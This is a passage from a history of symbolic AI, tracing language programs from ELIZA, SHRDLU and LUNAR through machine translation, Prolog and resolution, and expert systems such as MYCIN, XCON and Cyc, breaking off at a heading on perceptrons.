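In the same year, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published ELIZA, a program that produced fluent replies without using a grammar. People remember it as the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. ELIZA worked from a script, which listed keywords with their patterns and reply templates. In the best-known script, it played a psychotherapist.

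Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, prints a sample conversation in which the user types "My mother takes care of me". The script determines the reply as follows:

1. ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and swaps first and second person on the way. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which gives "your mother takes care of you".
2. "My" is the highest-ranking keyword in the sentence, so ELIZA tries the patterns listed under it.
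3. The first pattern is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0). A zero stands for any number of words, including none, and the bracketed part matches any word that the script marks as a family member. The pattern divides the sentence into an empty part, "your", another empty part, "mother", and "takes care of you".
4. The pattern has four reply templates, which ELIZA uses in turn. An earlier sentence about the user's mother had used up "Tell me more about your family". The next template is "Who else in your family", followed by the fifth part of the sentence.

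The result is "Who else in your family takes care of you". The user answers "My father", and the third template produces "Your father". A later remark about the father triggers the fourth template. When the user finally types "Bullies", which is not a keyword, ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with an earlier remark about a boyfriend, which it had stored for use when it found no keyword.

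The same rule would turn "My mother died" into "Who else in your family died". Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist may plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose. Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, and Weizenbaum thought it was dangerous that the illusion arose so easily. He argued that the test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what someone says. ELIZA could not, because it discarded nearly every sentence after replying to it.

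### Parsing with a grammar

Drawing conclusions from a sentence requires knowing at least who did what to whom, and ELIZA's patterns do not supply this. A parser works it out by applying a grammar, a set of rules for how words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. Six rules are enough for a small example:

1. A sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
2. A noun phrase can be an article and a noun ("an arrow").
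3. A noun phrase can be two nouns ("fruit salad").
4. A noun phrase can be a single noun ("fruit").
5. A verb phrase can be a verb and a noun phrase ("grows fruit").
6. A verb phrase can be a verb, a preposition and a noun phrase ("walks like a duck").

The parser also needs a dictionary that lists each word's possible classes. It then searches a tree in which the states are partial analyses, the moves are applications of rules, and the goal is an analysis that uses every word.

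To parse "The farmer grows fruit", the parser starts with rule 1, which requires a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. "The farmer" is a noun phrase by rule 2, so the rest must be a verb phrase. Rule 5 requires a verb, here "grows", and then another noun phrase. Rule 2 fails on "fruit" because there is no article, and rule 3 fails because only one word is left, but rule 4 succeeds. If the parser had tried rule 6 before rule 5, it would have found no preposition and gone back to try rule 5.

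The dictionary can also list "flies" as both a noun and a verb, and "like" as both a verb and a preposition. The same six rules then give two analyses for each of two sentences that *Communications of the ACM* credits to the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger.

| Sentence | "Flies" as verb (rules 4 and 6) | "Flies" as noun (rules 3 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Time flies like an arrow | Time passes as an arrow does | Insects of a kind named "time flies" are fond of an arrow |
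| Fruit flies like a banana | Fruit travels through the air as a banana does | Small insects are fond of a banana |

An English speaker takes the verb reading of the first sentence and the noun reading of the second, usually without noticing the alternatives. The grammar gives no basis for this difference, because the two sentences have the same word classes in the same order.

Some obvious fixes do not work. A rule that only living things can like something does not separate "Time flies like an arrow" from "Fruit flies like a banana", because it lets flies like an arrow as well as a banana. Listing "fruit flies" as a single noun gives the right reading of the banana sentence but the wrong reading of "Fruit flies off the stall in a high wind". A bigger grammar adds more ambiguity. Once it allows commands, "time" can be a verb, and the first sentence can also be an order to measure the speed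 of flies the way an arrow would.

The combinatorial explosion also occurs in parsing longer sentences. In "She saw the man in the park with a telescope", each phrase after "man" can attach to more than one earlier part of the sentence, which gives five analyses. Three such phrases give 14, and four give 42. ALPAC credited computers with revealing this ambiguity. It reported that ten years earlier most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences have only one grammatical analysis, until parsers that printed every analysis proved them wrong.

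### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

In Oettinger's examples, readers use knowledge about the world as well as grammar. According to Terry Winograd (1973), most earlier programs had handled one component of language at a time, such as grammar or the connections between meanings. His program SHRDLU, written at MIT and published in 1971, combined them for a world small enough to describe completely. The world contained coloured blocks and pyramids, a box, a table and a robot arm that moved things about. The arm and the objects existed only inside the computer, which drew them on a screen.

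SHRDLU used the state of this world to choose between analyses while it was still parsing. The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the blue pyramid should go onto a block that is in the box, or that the blue pyramid now on a block should go into the box. When the parser forms "the blue pyramid on the block" as a possible noun phrase, the program searches the scene for such an object. If no blue pyramid is on a block, it discards that analysis and tries the other one.

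Winograd, in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, describes the meanings of words and sentences as procedures that a program can carry out. The phrase "a red cube" becomes a search for a red block with equal sides. A command becomes a goal for the robot arm, and the program breaks it into smaller goals, much as the General Problem Solver did. To pick up a block that has a pyramid on top, the program first has to find somewhere to put the pyramid. It keeps a record of these goals, so it can explain why it moved the pyramid by citing the larger goal that required the move.

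SHRDLU could also work out what "it" referred to, and ask which pyramid the user meant. It was the most impressive language program of its time, but it relied heavily on the simplicity of the blocks world. That world contained a handful of objects with a few properties each, and the program had a complete and correct record of them. A program that reads a newspaper has no such record to check a noun phrase against. Pierce had warned in 1966, in a statement attached to the ALPAC report, that work with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive".

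### LUNAR and the moon rocks

A database has some of the blocks world's advantages, since it is also a complete list of the things a question can be about, and people had practical reasons to ask it questions. William Woods and colleagues at Bolt Beranek and Newman built LUNAR for NASA so that geologists could query chemical analyses of Apollo 11 rocks in ordinary English. Woods (1978) reports in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that it had a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical measurements.

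LUNAR's grammar was an augmented transition network, a set of diagrams in which arrows called arcs connect states. The parser moves from state to state as it reads. A word arc uses up one word of a given class, while a jump arc changes state without using a word. A push arc suspends the current diagram, runs another to find a whole phrase, and then returns.

In "Give me all lunar samples with magnetite", word arcs in the noun-phrase diagram match "all", "lunar" and "samples". A push arc then starts the prepositional-phrase diagram, which matches "with" and pushes to a new copy of the noun-phrase diagram. In that copy, a jump arc skips the places for an article and an adjective, and a word arc matches "magnetite". The network is "augmented" because it can also store partial results and test conditions on them, for example that a subject and its verb are both plural.

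A second set of rules turned the parse into a short program that searched the table. A geologist could therefore ask for the average concentration of aluminium in high-alkali rocks without knowing that the database recorded aluminium as an oxide and the rocks under a type code.

Woods's team tested a preliminary version of LUNAR at a lunar science conference in 1971, where, according to VICE's *How NASA's Forgotten Search Engine for Moon Rocks Boosted AI*, geologists asked 111 questions. LUNAR answered 78 per cent correctly, failed on 12 per cent because of clerical errors such as mistakes in dictionary entries, and failed on 10 per cent because its parser or rules for meaning could not handle them. The geologists had no instructions on how to phrase their questions, but Woods excluded comparisons, which the program could not yet process, and questions about anything outside the database.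 VICE also reports that LUNAR did much worse with people who were not geologists, and Woods acknowledges that it never went through real operational use.

### Conceptual dependency

LUNAR and SHRDLU represented meaning in terms specific to their databases. Roger Schank, who worked at Stanford and later at Yale, wanted a representation that would work for any subject and any language. Conceptual dependency, which he developed from the late 1960s, describes events with about a dozen basic acts. PTRANS is a change of place, ATRANS a transfer of possession, MTRANS a transfer of information, and INGEST taking something into the body. Each act has slots for who does it, what it affects, and where that thing comes from and goes to.

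"John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" have different verbs and subjects, but both become an ATRANS (a transfer of possession) of a book from John to Mary. "John sold Mary a book" becomes two transfers, the book from John to Mary and money from Mary to John, each the reason for the other.

This saves work on inference, because a programmer can state once that after an ATRANS the receiver has the thing and the giver no longer does, and the rule holds for giving, selling, lending, stealing and every other verb that maps onto ATRANS. In the mid-1970s Schank's group used the scheme to produce paraphrases and to draw conclusions that a text did not state. However, the scheme loses detail. Lending and giving differ in whether the owner expects the thing back, so the programmer has to represent that expectation separately, and the dozen acts provide no method for doing so.

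Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson added scripts in 1977. Unlike ELIZA's scripts, these list the usual events of a familiar situation in order. The restaurant script includes entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Given a story in which John orders lobster, pays and goes home, a program with this script can infer that John probably ate the lobster, even though this isn't in the story.

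### Two systems in daily use

Meanwhile some translation systems had gone into regular service. Canada has to publish its weather forecasts in English and French, and from 1977 a program called Météo translated them. A group at the University of Montreal built it, and later versions ran until 2001, handling tens of thousands of words a day. In its early years Météo failed to analyse about one sentence in five, often because of a typing error or an unknown word, and passed those sentences to a human translator.

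Weather bulletins avoid most of the difficulties that defeat a general grammar. They use a few sentence patterns, many without a verb, such as "Cloudy with a few showers this afternoon". The vocabulary is small, and a large part of it is place names. Words that are ambiguous elsewhere have one meaning, so "showers" is always *averses* (rain) and never *douches* (bathrooms). Forecasters write the same kind of text every day, so rules fitted to last year's bulletins also fit this year's. The Georgetown demonstration used text specially chosen to be this regular, whereas the weather office produced large amounts of it in its normal work.

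Limiting a system to one subject was not enough to make machine translation practical. The Montreal group later worked on aircraft maintenance manuals, which contain many thousands of terms and long strings of nouns that can be grouped in many ways. The Canadian government ended that project in 1981 because the translations would have cost too much.

SYSTRAN translated general text, but badly. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, founded the company in 1968, and the US Air Force began using its Russian-English system in 1970. The European Commission adopted an English-French version in the mid-1970s. SYSTRAN relied on a fairly shallow analysis of sentence structure and on very large dictionaries, with many rules that chose a translation based on nearby words or the document's subject. Programmers kept extending the analysis and the dictionaries for decades.

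Machine translation was useful to Air Force analysts because they wanted to find out what a Russian paper was about and could often guess a garbled term from their knowledge of the subject. ALPAC had likewise said that scientists can use foreign journals in their own field with only a little knowledge of the language. Customers who needed better translations limited the language of the source text. Xerox, which used SYSTRAN for its manuals from 1978, had its writers use a restricted English with a fixed vocabulary and simple sentences.

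### The need for background knowledge

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that better grammars would not be enough for machine translation. In one of his examples, a child looks for a toy box and finds it, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader takes the pen to be a playpen, because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. A grammar does not contain this fact, and a dictionary could not list all such facts because their number is practically unlimited. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible, because a program would need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary.

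Few researchers disputed the diagnosis. The MIT machine translation researcher Victor Yngve wrote in a 1964 paper, quoted by ALPAC, that the field had come up against a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines understood the text. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, observed in 1977 that nearly all AI programs for language strongly emphasized the role of knowledge. Researchers differed over how to give programs that knowledge.

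Marvin Minsky of MIT suggested in 1974 that people store their knowledge of familiar situations as frames, which are structures with slots and default values to fill them. Suppose that in a story, Jane is going to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. The text does not mention a present, but a frame for birthday parties has a slot for one, and the kite fits it. Schank's scripts are similar but also specify the order of events. Frames and scripts explain how a program could use background knowledge once it has the right frame or script, but not how it should choose that one from thousands or what it should do when events depart from the usual course, as when a restaurant catches fire after the customer has ordered. People also had to write every frame and script by hand.

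Weizenbaum proposed a successor to ELIZA that would show where its knowledge ended, instead of hiding its ignorance, and learn more from the people who talked to it. Others planned to write an encyclopaedia of general knowledge for computers, most ambitiously in the Cyc project, which began in 1984.

The proposal that worked best in practice was to limit programs to a small subject. Josselson (1971) reviewed machine translation and concluded that it worked best in a small subarea of language. According to Klinger's *Recent Computer Science Research in Natural Language Processing*, by the mid-1970s translation had been replaced as the goal by much narrower aims, such as letting people ask a computer questions in something close to English. The National Bureau of Standards' *An Overview of Computer-Based Natural Language Processing* (1983) reported that companies had recently begun to sell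 such programs.

Narrowing the subject made the knowledge problem manageable but did not solve it, because each new subject needed its own dictionary and rules for meaning, and few facts about moon rocks were useful for weather or aircraft. Winograd, whose blocks world had been the best evidence for the approach, went further in a 1986 book with Fernando Flores, arguing that no set of explicit rules could capture the background people rely on to understand one another. Speech researchers at IBM had already largely given up writing such rules and instead used large collections of text to estimate which words were likely to follow others.

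## Logic programming and expert systems, 1965 to the 1990s

In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules in logic, and a general procedure derives the answers. Expert systems use if-then rules from specialists and usually cover one narrow field, such as blood infections. Both keep the knowledge separate from the procedure that uses it, so in principle people can add knowledge without rewriting the program.

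### Resolution

The Logic Theorist had three methods of proof, and a logic textbook contains many more. In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson showed that a program needs only one. Textbook steps are small so that a person can see at a glance that each is correct. Robinson argued in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* that a computer can take much larger steps.

Resolution works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or". Here are two:

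- ~Parent(x, y) ∨ Older(x, y)
- Parent(Ann, Bob)

The variables x and y can stand for anyone, so the upper clause means that every parent is older than their child. It contains "not Parent" and the lower clause contains "Parent". If x is Ann and y is Bob, these two parts cannot both be true, so the remaining part, Older(Ann, Bob), must be true. Every resolution step takes a statement in one clause and its negation in another, makes them match, cancels them, and joins what is left.

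The matching is called unification. The procedure compares two expressions from left to right and stops where they differ. If one has a variable at that point, and the variable does not occur inside the expression it has to match, the procedure replaces the variable with that expression everywhere and continues. Otherwise the match fails. Parent(x, Bob) and Parent(Ann, y) both become Parent(Ann, Bob), while Parent(Ann, y) and Parent(Carol, y) cannot match.

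Unification gives variables values only where a match requires it. Matching Parent(x, y) with Parent(Ann, z) sets x to Ann and leaves the child unspecified. Earlier theorem provers replaced the variables with particular objects and then tested the results, which meant guessing the right objects. In one of Robinson's examples, two clauses produce a contradiction in a single resolution step, while the older method would have had to generate about 10²⁵⁶ clauses to find it.

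To prove a theorem, the program adds the theorem's negation to its stored facts and rules and looks for a contradiction. If someone asks whether Ann is older than anybody, the negation is ~Older(Ann, w). Resolving it with the rule gives ~Parent(Ann, w), and resolving that with the fact about Bob sets w to Bob and leaves an empty clause, which is a contradiction. The negation is therefore false, and the value of w answers the question. Cordell Green used this method in QA3, a 1969 question-answering program, and showed that it could also plan a robot's actions.

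Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, resolution will eventually produce the empty clause, though it may take a very long time. The plain procedure, which Robinson called "very inefficient", resolves every possible pair of clauses, adds the results to the set and starts again, whatever the question is. Given only that 0 is a number and that x + 1 is a number whenever x is, it derives that 1 is a number, then 2, then 3, and never stops. Robinson added a test that detects this case, but Alonzo Church had proved in the 1930s that no procedure can detect every case in which the search never ends.

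Resolution also repeated work. If a clause has ten parts to cancel, a program can cancel them in 3,628,800 different orders, and early systems would try them all. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, describes the systems available to Green as "intolerably redundant, combinatorially explosive, and unnatural in behavior". Winograd, who had written SHRDLU's knowledge as procedures, also argued that people do not reason from tidy sets of axioms. By 1973 most AI researchers in North America regarded resolution as discredited.

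### Rules as procedures

Robert Kowalski, a logician at Edinburgh, was among those who kept working on resolution. In 1971 he and Donald Kuehner published SL-resolution, a version that starts from the question and works on one selected part of a clause at a time. The method avoided repeating the same steps in different orders and ignored facts unrelated to the question.

The other improvement was to restrict what a clause can contain. A Horn clause, named after the logician Alfred Horn, has at most one conclusion:

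A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ

A clause with no conditions states a fact. A Horn clause cannot state that Ann is in Paris or Rome without specifying which, but Horn clauses can express anything a computer can compute.

In 1972 Kowalski realised that a clause of the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ" can be read in two ways. As logic, it means that A is true whenever all the conditions are, and as a program, it means that to solve A, the machine should solve B₁, then B₂, and so on. In the second reading, A is the name of a procedure, and the conditions are the other procedures it calls. Kowalski (1979) summed this up as Algorithm = Logic + Control. The clauses determine which answers are correct, and the order in which the machine works through them determines how long it takes to find one.

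Alain Colmerauer came to the same idea from language processing. He had led the Montreal translation project that later produced Météo, and in Marseille he wanted a program that could read French and draw conclusions from it. According to *The birth of Prolog* (Colmerauer and Roussel, 1992), nobody in the group set out to create a programming language. Kowalski visited in 1971 and 1972, and Philippe Roussel wrote the first Prolog system in autumn 1972. The name, which Roussel's wife suggested, is short for *programmation en logique*.

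The first large Prolog program had 610 clauses and conversed in French. The team told it that every psychiatrist is a person, that every person a psychiatrist analyses is sick, and that Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. It answered that Jacques is a person and is in Marseille, but when asked whether he was sick, it replied that it did not know. Its vocabulary consisted of pronouns, articles and prepositions. It recognised other words by their endings, and proper names by an asterisk that the user had to type before them.

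### A query for Ann's grandchildren

The following Prolog program contains four facts and a rule. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma between conditions means "and", and words that start with a capital letter are variables.

```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(ann, carol).
parent(carol, dave).
parent(carol, eve).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The query `grandparent(ann, W)` asks for Ann's grandchildren. Prolog handles it as follows:

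1. The query matches the conclusion of the rule, with X set to Ann. This leaves two goals, `parent(ann, Y)` and `parent(Y, W)`.
2. Prolog takes the leftmost goal and reads the facts from the top. The first match sets Y to Bob.
3. The remaining goal is now `parent(bob, W)`. Bob has no children in the program, so nothing matches.
4. Prolog backtracks, which means that it returns to its latest choice and undoes it. The next matching fact sets Y to Carol.
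5. The remaining goal is `parent(carol, W)`, which matches with W set to Dave. No goals are left, so Prolog answers Dave. If the user asks for another answer, it backtracks again and finds Eve.

This is a tree search. Each state is a list of goals still to solve, a move replaces a goal with the conditions of a matching clause, and the search succeeds when the list is empty. The tree branches at Ann's two children and again at Carol's. Prolog searches depth-first, following one branch to its end before trying another, so it has to store only the current branch.

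The same five lines answer other questions. The query `grandparent(W, dave)` returns Ann, because the rule does not fix which person is the input. In a database of thousands of families, however, this query would be slow, because Prolog would go through every parent in turn. Starting with the second condition would lead straight to Carol, so a programmer who expects this query has to write the conditions in the other order.

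Order can also decide whether Prolog finds an answer. Suppose a program contains the rule that X is married to Y if Y is married to X, followed by the fact that Ann is married to Tom. If a user asks whom Tom is married to, Prolog applies the rule and looks for someone married to Tom. It then applies the rule again, which brings back the original question, so it never reaches the fact. If the fact comes before the rule, Prolog returns Ann, but it returns Ann again every time the user asks for another answer.

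Kowalski, who had studied search methods, at first found it hard to accept a strategy that could miss an answer in this way, and he did not accept Prolog until about 1976. The Marseille group made a similar compromise in 1973, when it dropped the check in unification that stops a program from replacing a variable with an expression containing that variable, because the check took too long and leaving it out rarely mattered. These choices made Prolog practical to use, but it no longer met the guarantees of the logic behind it.

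### Negation as failure

Many rules depend on something being false, such as the rule that a person is childless if they have no children. Horn clauses cannot express such rules, and the facts about Ann's family do not state that Bob has no children. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, analysed Prolog programmers' rule of concluding "not P" when every possible attempt to prove P fails. Prolog looks for a child of Bob, finds none, and concludes that Bob is childless. Travellers use railway timetables in the same way, inferring that only the trains listed run.

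In ordinary logic, a statement you cannot prove may still be true, and new information never cancels an old conclusion. A logic program that treats unprovable statements as false can lose conclusions when facts are added. If it has no record of Bob having children, it concludes that he is childless, but it drops that conclusion once a programmer adds the fact that Bob is the father of Fay. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic.

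Clark justified the rule by treating a program's facts and rules as complete definitions. In the completed program, the four facts about parents become a definition in which X is a parent of Y if and only if the pair is one of the four listed. Ordinary logic can then prove that Bob has no children, assuming that different names refer to different people. Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached through negation as failure follows from the completed program.

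Prolog can miss some conclusions. Suppose a program has three rules: Ann comes if it rains, Ann comes if it does not rain, and it rains if it rains. In ordinary logic Ann comes, because it either rains or does not. Prolog tries to prove that it rains, but the only rule for rain requires proving the same thing, so Prolog loops.

This rule lets a programmer leave out everything that is false. To describe a room in which a robot moves boxes, the programmer can state that a box stays where it was unless some action moved it, instead of listing every action that does not move it. The rule can give wrong answers when records are incomplete. If a hospital database has no entry for a patient's penicillin allergy, a program using the rule would conclude that the patient is not allergic, though the entry may be missing only because nobody asked.

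Two later languages kept Prolog's rules but dropped its search strategy. Datalog leaves out compound expressions such as lists, so a system can derive every consequence of the facts and rules in a database and is certain to finish. Answer set programming kept negation as failure but treats a program as the description of a problem. A solver looks for whole sets of conclusions that fit the rules, often using techniques from SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true.

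### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

Expert systems used rules that were usually true, not rules that always were. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and later meningitis. It had about 500 rules, which its authors wrote with specialists in infectious disease. One of them concerns an organism in a laboratory sample:

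- If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN started from the question of which organisms needed treatment and worked backwards through the rules, much like Prolog. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information. The doctor could ask the reason for a question, and MYCIN would show the rule it was working on.

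The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that represents how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, both positive, the combined factor is

a + b − ab

A second rule supporting *Bacteroides* at 0.5 would therefore raise the certainty from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. When a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's certainty by that of its least certain condition. With one condition at 0.8 and the others certain, the 0.6 rule contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

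Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* explains the formula in terms of probability theory. A positive factor corresponds to how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.5 means twice as likely, 0.6 means 2.5 times, and 0.8 means five times. Combining 0.6 and 0.5 amounts to multiplying 2.5 by 2, which gives 5, or a factor of 0.8. This is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false.

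They often are not. In Heckerman's main example, Mr. Holmes's neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. The calls raise his belief in the alarm to 0.95, and a rule from alarm to burglary raises his belief in a burglary to 0.94. Then he hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The news makes him more certain that the alarm rang, so the rules make him more certain of a burglary too. But Holmes should now think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

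Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not fix this. If nobody had phoned, news of an earthquake should not change Holmes's mind about a burglary. Heckerman attributes the problem to a difference between logical and uncertain rules. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, no matter how one learned that they are parallel or what else one knows, but how strongly an alarm suggests a burglary depends on both. The certainty factor model also requires experts to judge how strongly a symptom suggests a disease, although doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. Bayesian networks avoid both problems, and researchers increasingly turned to them in the late 1980s.

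### How MYCIN compared with specialists

MYCIN did well when tested, despite these theoretical faults. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a doctor who did not know the program's rules chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each read summaries of the cases and prescribed drugs. MYCIN received only the same summaries. Counting the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

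Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A rating counted as acceptable if the specialist considered the prescription equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the choice, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
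|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists. The hospital's own doctors had also covered every treatable infection, but they often did so by prescribing several drugs when one or none would have been enough.

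The experts showed little agreement in their ratings. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four would have added a second drug, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success partly to thoroughness, since it always checked for a rare disease once somebody had written rules for it.

No hospital used MYCIN in routine care. For each consultation, a doctor had to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal, and nobody had settled who would be liable for bad advice. The evaluation tested whether the advice was good, but Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it.

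### XCON and the labour of writing rules

XCON, by contrast, was in daily commercial use throughout the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers to order, from thousands of possible parts, and orders often lacked a cable or included components that did not fit together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on the program, first called R1, in 1978, and Digital started using it in 1980. It checked each order, added missing parts, and worked out where everything should go in the cabinets. A typical rule was that if the program was placing a power supply, one was available, and there was room next to a module in the cabinet that needed one, it should put the power supply there.

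XCON hardly searched. At each stage its rules contained enough knowledge to choose a step that it would not have to undo, so it worked forward from the order without backtracking. It was a nearly extreme case of what Newell and Simon meant by using knowledge to keep a search small. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders, and Digital estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is the company's own, but Digital relied on the program for years and had earlier failed to write a conventional one for the same job.

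XCON began with fewer than 800 rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, and roughly half of them changed every year. Digital kept introducing new products, and a new rule could interfere with old ones that its author had never read. A staff of specialists maintained the system and eventually had to reorganise all the rules so that people could navigate them.

Critics took this upkeep as evidence that hand-written rules do not scale. A defender could answer that any program describing a changing catalogue has to change with it, and that editing a rule is easier than finding the right place to edit in a conventional program. Both sides have a fair point. The product changes were unavoidable, but the rule-based method created the work of figuring out how thousands of rules affected each other.

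Getting the rules in the first place was equally hard. The MYCIN team's chapter *Knowledge Engineering* defines knowledge acquisition as the "transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise" from a source to a program. The transformation takes most of the time. An interviewer asks a specialist how they decide, writes down some rules, and runs them on a real case. The specialist objects to the result and mentions a new exception, and the two revise the rules. Experts can usually judge a case faster than they can explain their judgement. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's work on expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck of the field.

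Even a correct rule could omit the knowledge behind it. William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN, gave an example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One MYCIN rule was not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but the rule did not include that reason. MYCIN could therefore cite the rule to a doctor but could not explain it or work out when breaking it might be justified, such as when the infection threatened the child's life. Clancey concluded that the rules summarized a deeper understanding of disease, and that people needed that understanding in explicit form to change the rules safely.

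Some researchers tried to avoid the interviews by having programs derive rules from recorded cases. Inductive logic programming did this for rules like Prolog's. Many companies gave up their expert systems around 1990, part of what people later called an AI winter. Rule-based programs stayed in use where the knowledge was already written down, as in tax law or insurance policies, but they were usually not called AI.

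### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what its planners called the fifth generation of computers, after four that ran from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. The new machines were meant to store large amounts of knowledge, reason from it, and converse with people in ordinary language. The project cost about ¥54 billion, more than $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate, and all the major Japanese computer manufacturers took part.

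The planners chose logic programming as the link between these applications and the hardware. When a question matches several clauses, different processors can explore them at the same time, so a machine with many processors should run logic programs quickly. The target was at least 100 million inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one step in a query like the one about Ann. The plan also included a personal computer for Prolog within three years. Governments abroad responded with their own programmes, including Britain's Alvey programme and the Strategic Computing Initiative in the United States.

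The project built its parallel machines, with hundreds of processors, and they reached roughly the lower end of the target speed. Almost no one outside the project used them. Ordinary processors had become so much faster that a standard workstation with a good Prolog compiler was the better purchase. Conversation in ordinary language remained far off. Kowalski (2014), in *History of Logic Programming*, writes that the project did not achieve its objectives and that interest in parallel hardware, logic programming and AI applications declined worldwide.

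Kowalski nevertheless argues that it was ahead of its time. One piece of evidence is tabling, in which a Prolog system records the questions it is already working on. This prevents many endless loops, including the one about Tom's marriage. Datalog and answer set programming avoid such loops by other means. This evidence supports logic programming better than it supports the Japanese project, whose own language, KL1, committed to one matching clause and gave up backtracking to keep hundreds of processors from interfering with one another.

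In *Middle History of Logic Programming*, Carl Hewitt (2009), who designed the Planner language that Winograd had used, disputes the idea Kowalski valued most, that computation is always a form of deduction. When many processes run at once and send each other messages, the result can depend on which message arrives first, and nobody can deduce the order of arrival from the program. This objection applies to large parallel systems, such as the one the Japanese project was building, but not to a query like the one about Ann's grandchildren.

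### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas that American computer companies had formed partly in response to Japan's plans. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked the general knowledge that everyone takes for granted, such as that people are awake when they eat. Lenat proposed to write this knowledge by hand in a form of logic, though Bar-Hillel had considered such an encyclopaedia impossible. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading ordinary text.

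In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The work continued at a company, Cycorp, from the mid-1990s. After three decades Cyc contained about 25 million rules and facts and had taken about 2,000 person-years. People still entered much of the knowledge by hand.

Cyc's size created problems that smaller systems could ignore. A statement can be true in one setting and false in another. Dracula is a vampire in fiction, for example, but vampires do not exist in reality. Cyc therefore divides its knowledge into thousands of contexts, each internally consistent. It also uses more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, because a single general procedure would be far too slow on so much knowledge.

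When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994, Cyc could respond to a request for someone relaxing by finding a picture of three men with surfboards. The caption did not mention relaxation, but Cyc made the connection using its knowledge of what people do at the beach. Pratt had also prepared a long list of simple questions about everyday life, but Cyc lacked the knowledge to deal with most of them. Later the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to turn doctors' questions into database searches for suitable patients, a task much closer to LUNAR's than to general common sense.

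Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it always needed more knowledge and never began to learn on its own. That verdict is hard to check in detail because Cycorp kept most of the system private and published few tests that outsiders could repeat.

Lenat defended the approach until his death in 2023. In a paper that year with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, he argued that Cyc can lay out every step of an argument and the arguments against it, and that language models cannot be relied on to do so. This is an advantage where someone has to check the reasoning, but it does not vindicate the 1984 plan, which was for Cyc to start with hand-written knowledge and acquire most of what it knew by reading.

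## How machine learning became a separate field, 1959 to the 1990s

Research on learning was part of artificial intelligence when the Dartmouth proposal and Samuel's 1959 checkers paper were written. By the early 1980s, however, the leading AI textbooks contained almost nothing on neural networks. AI researchers had excluded much of the research on learning from their field long before anyone equated AI with learning.

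### Perceptrons and pattern recognition

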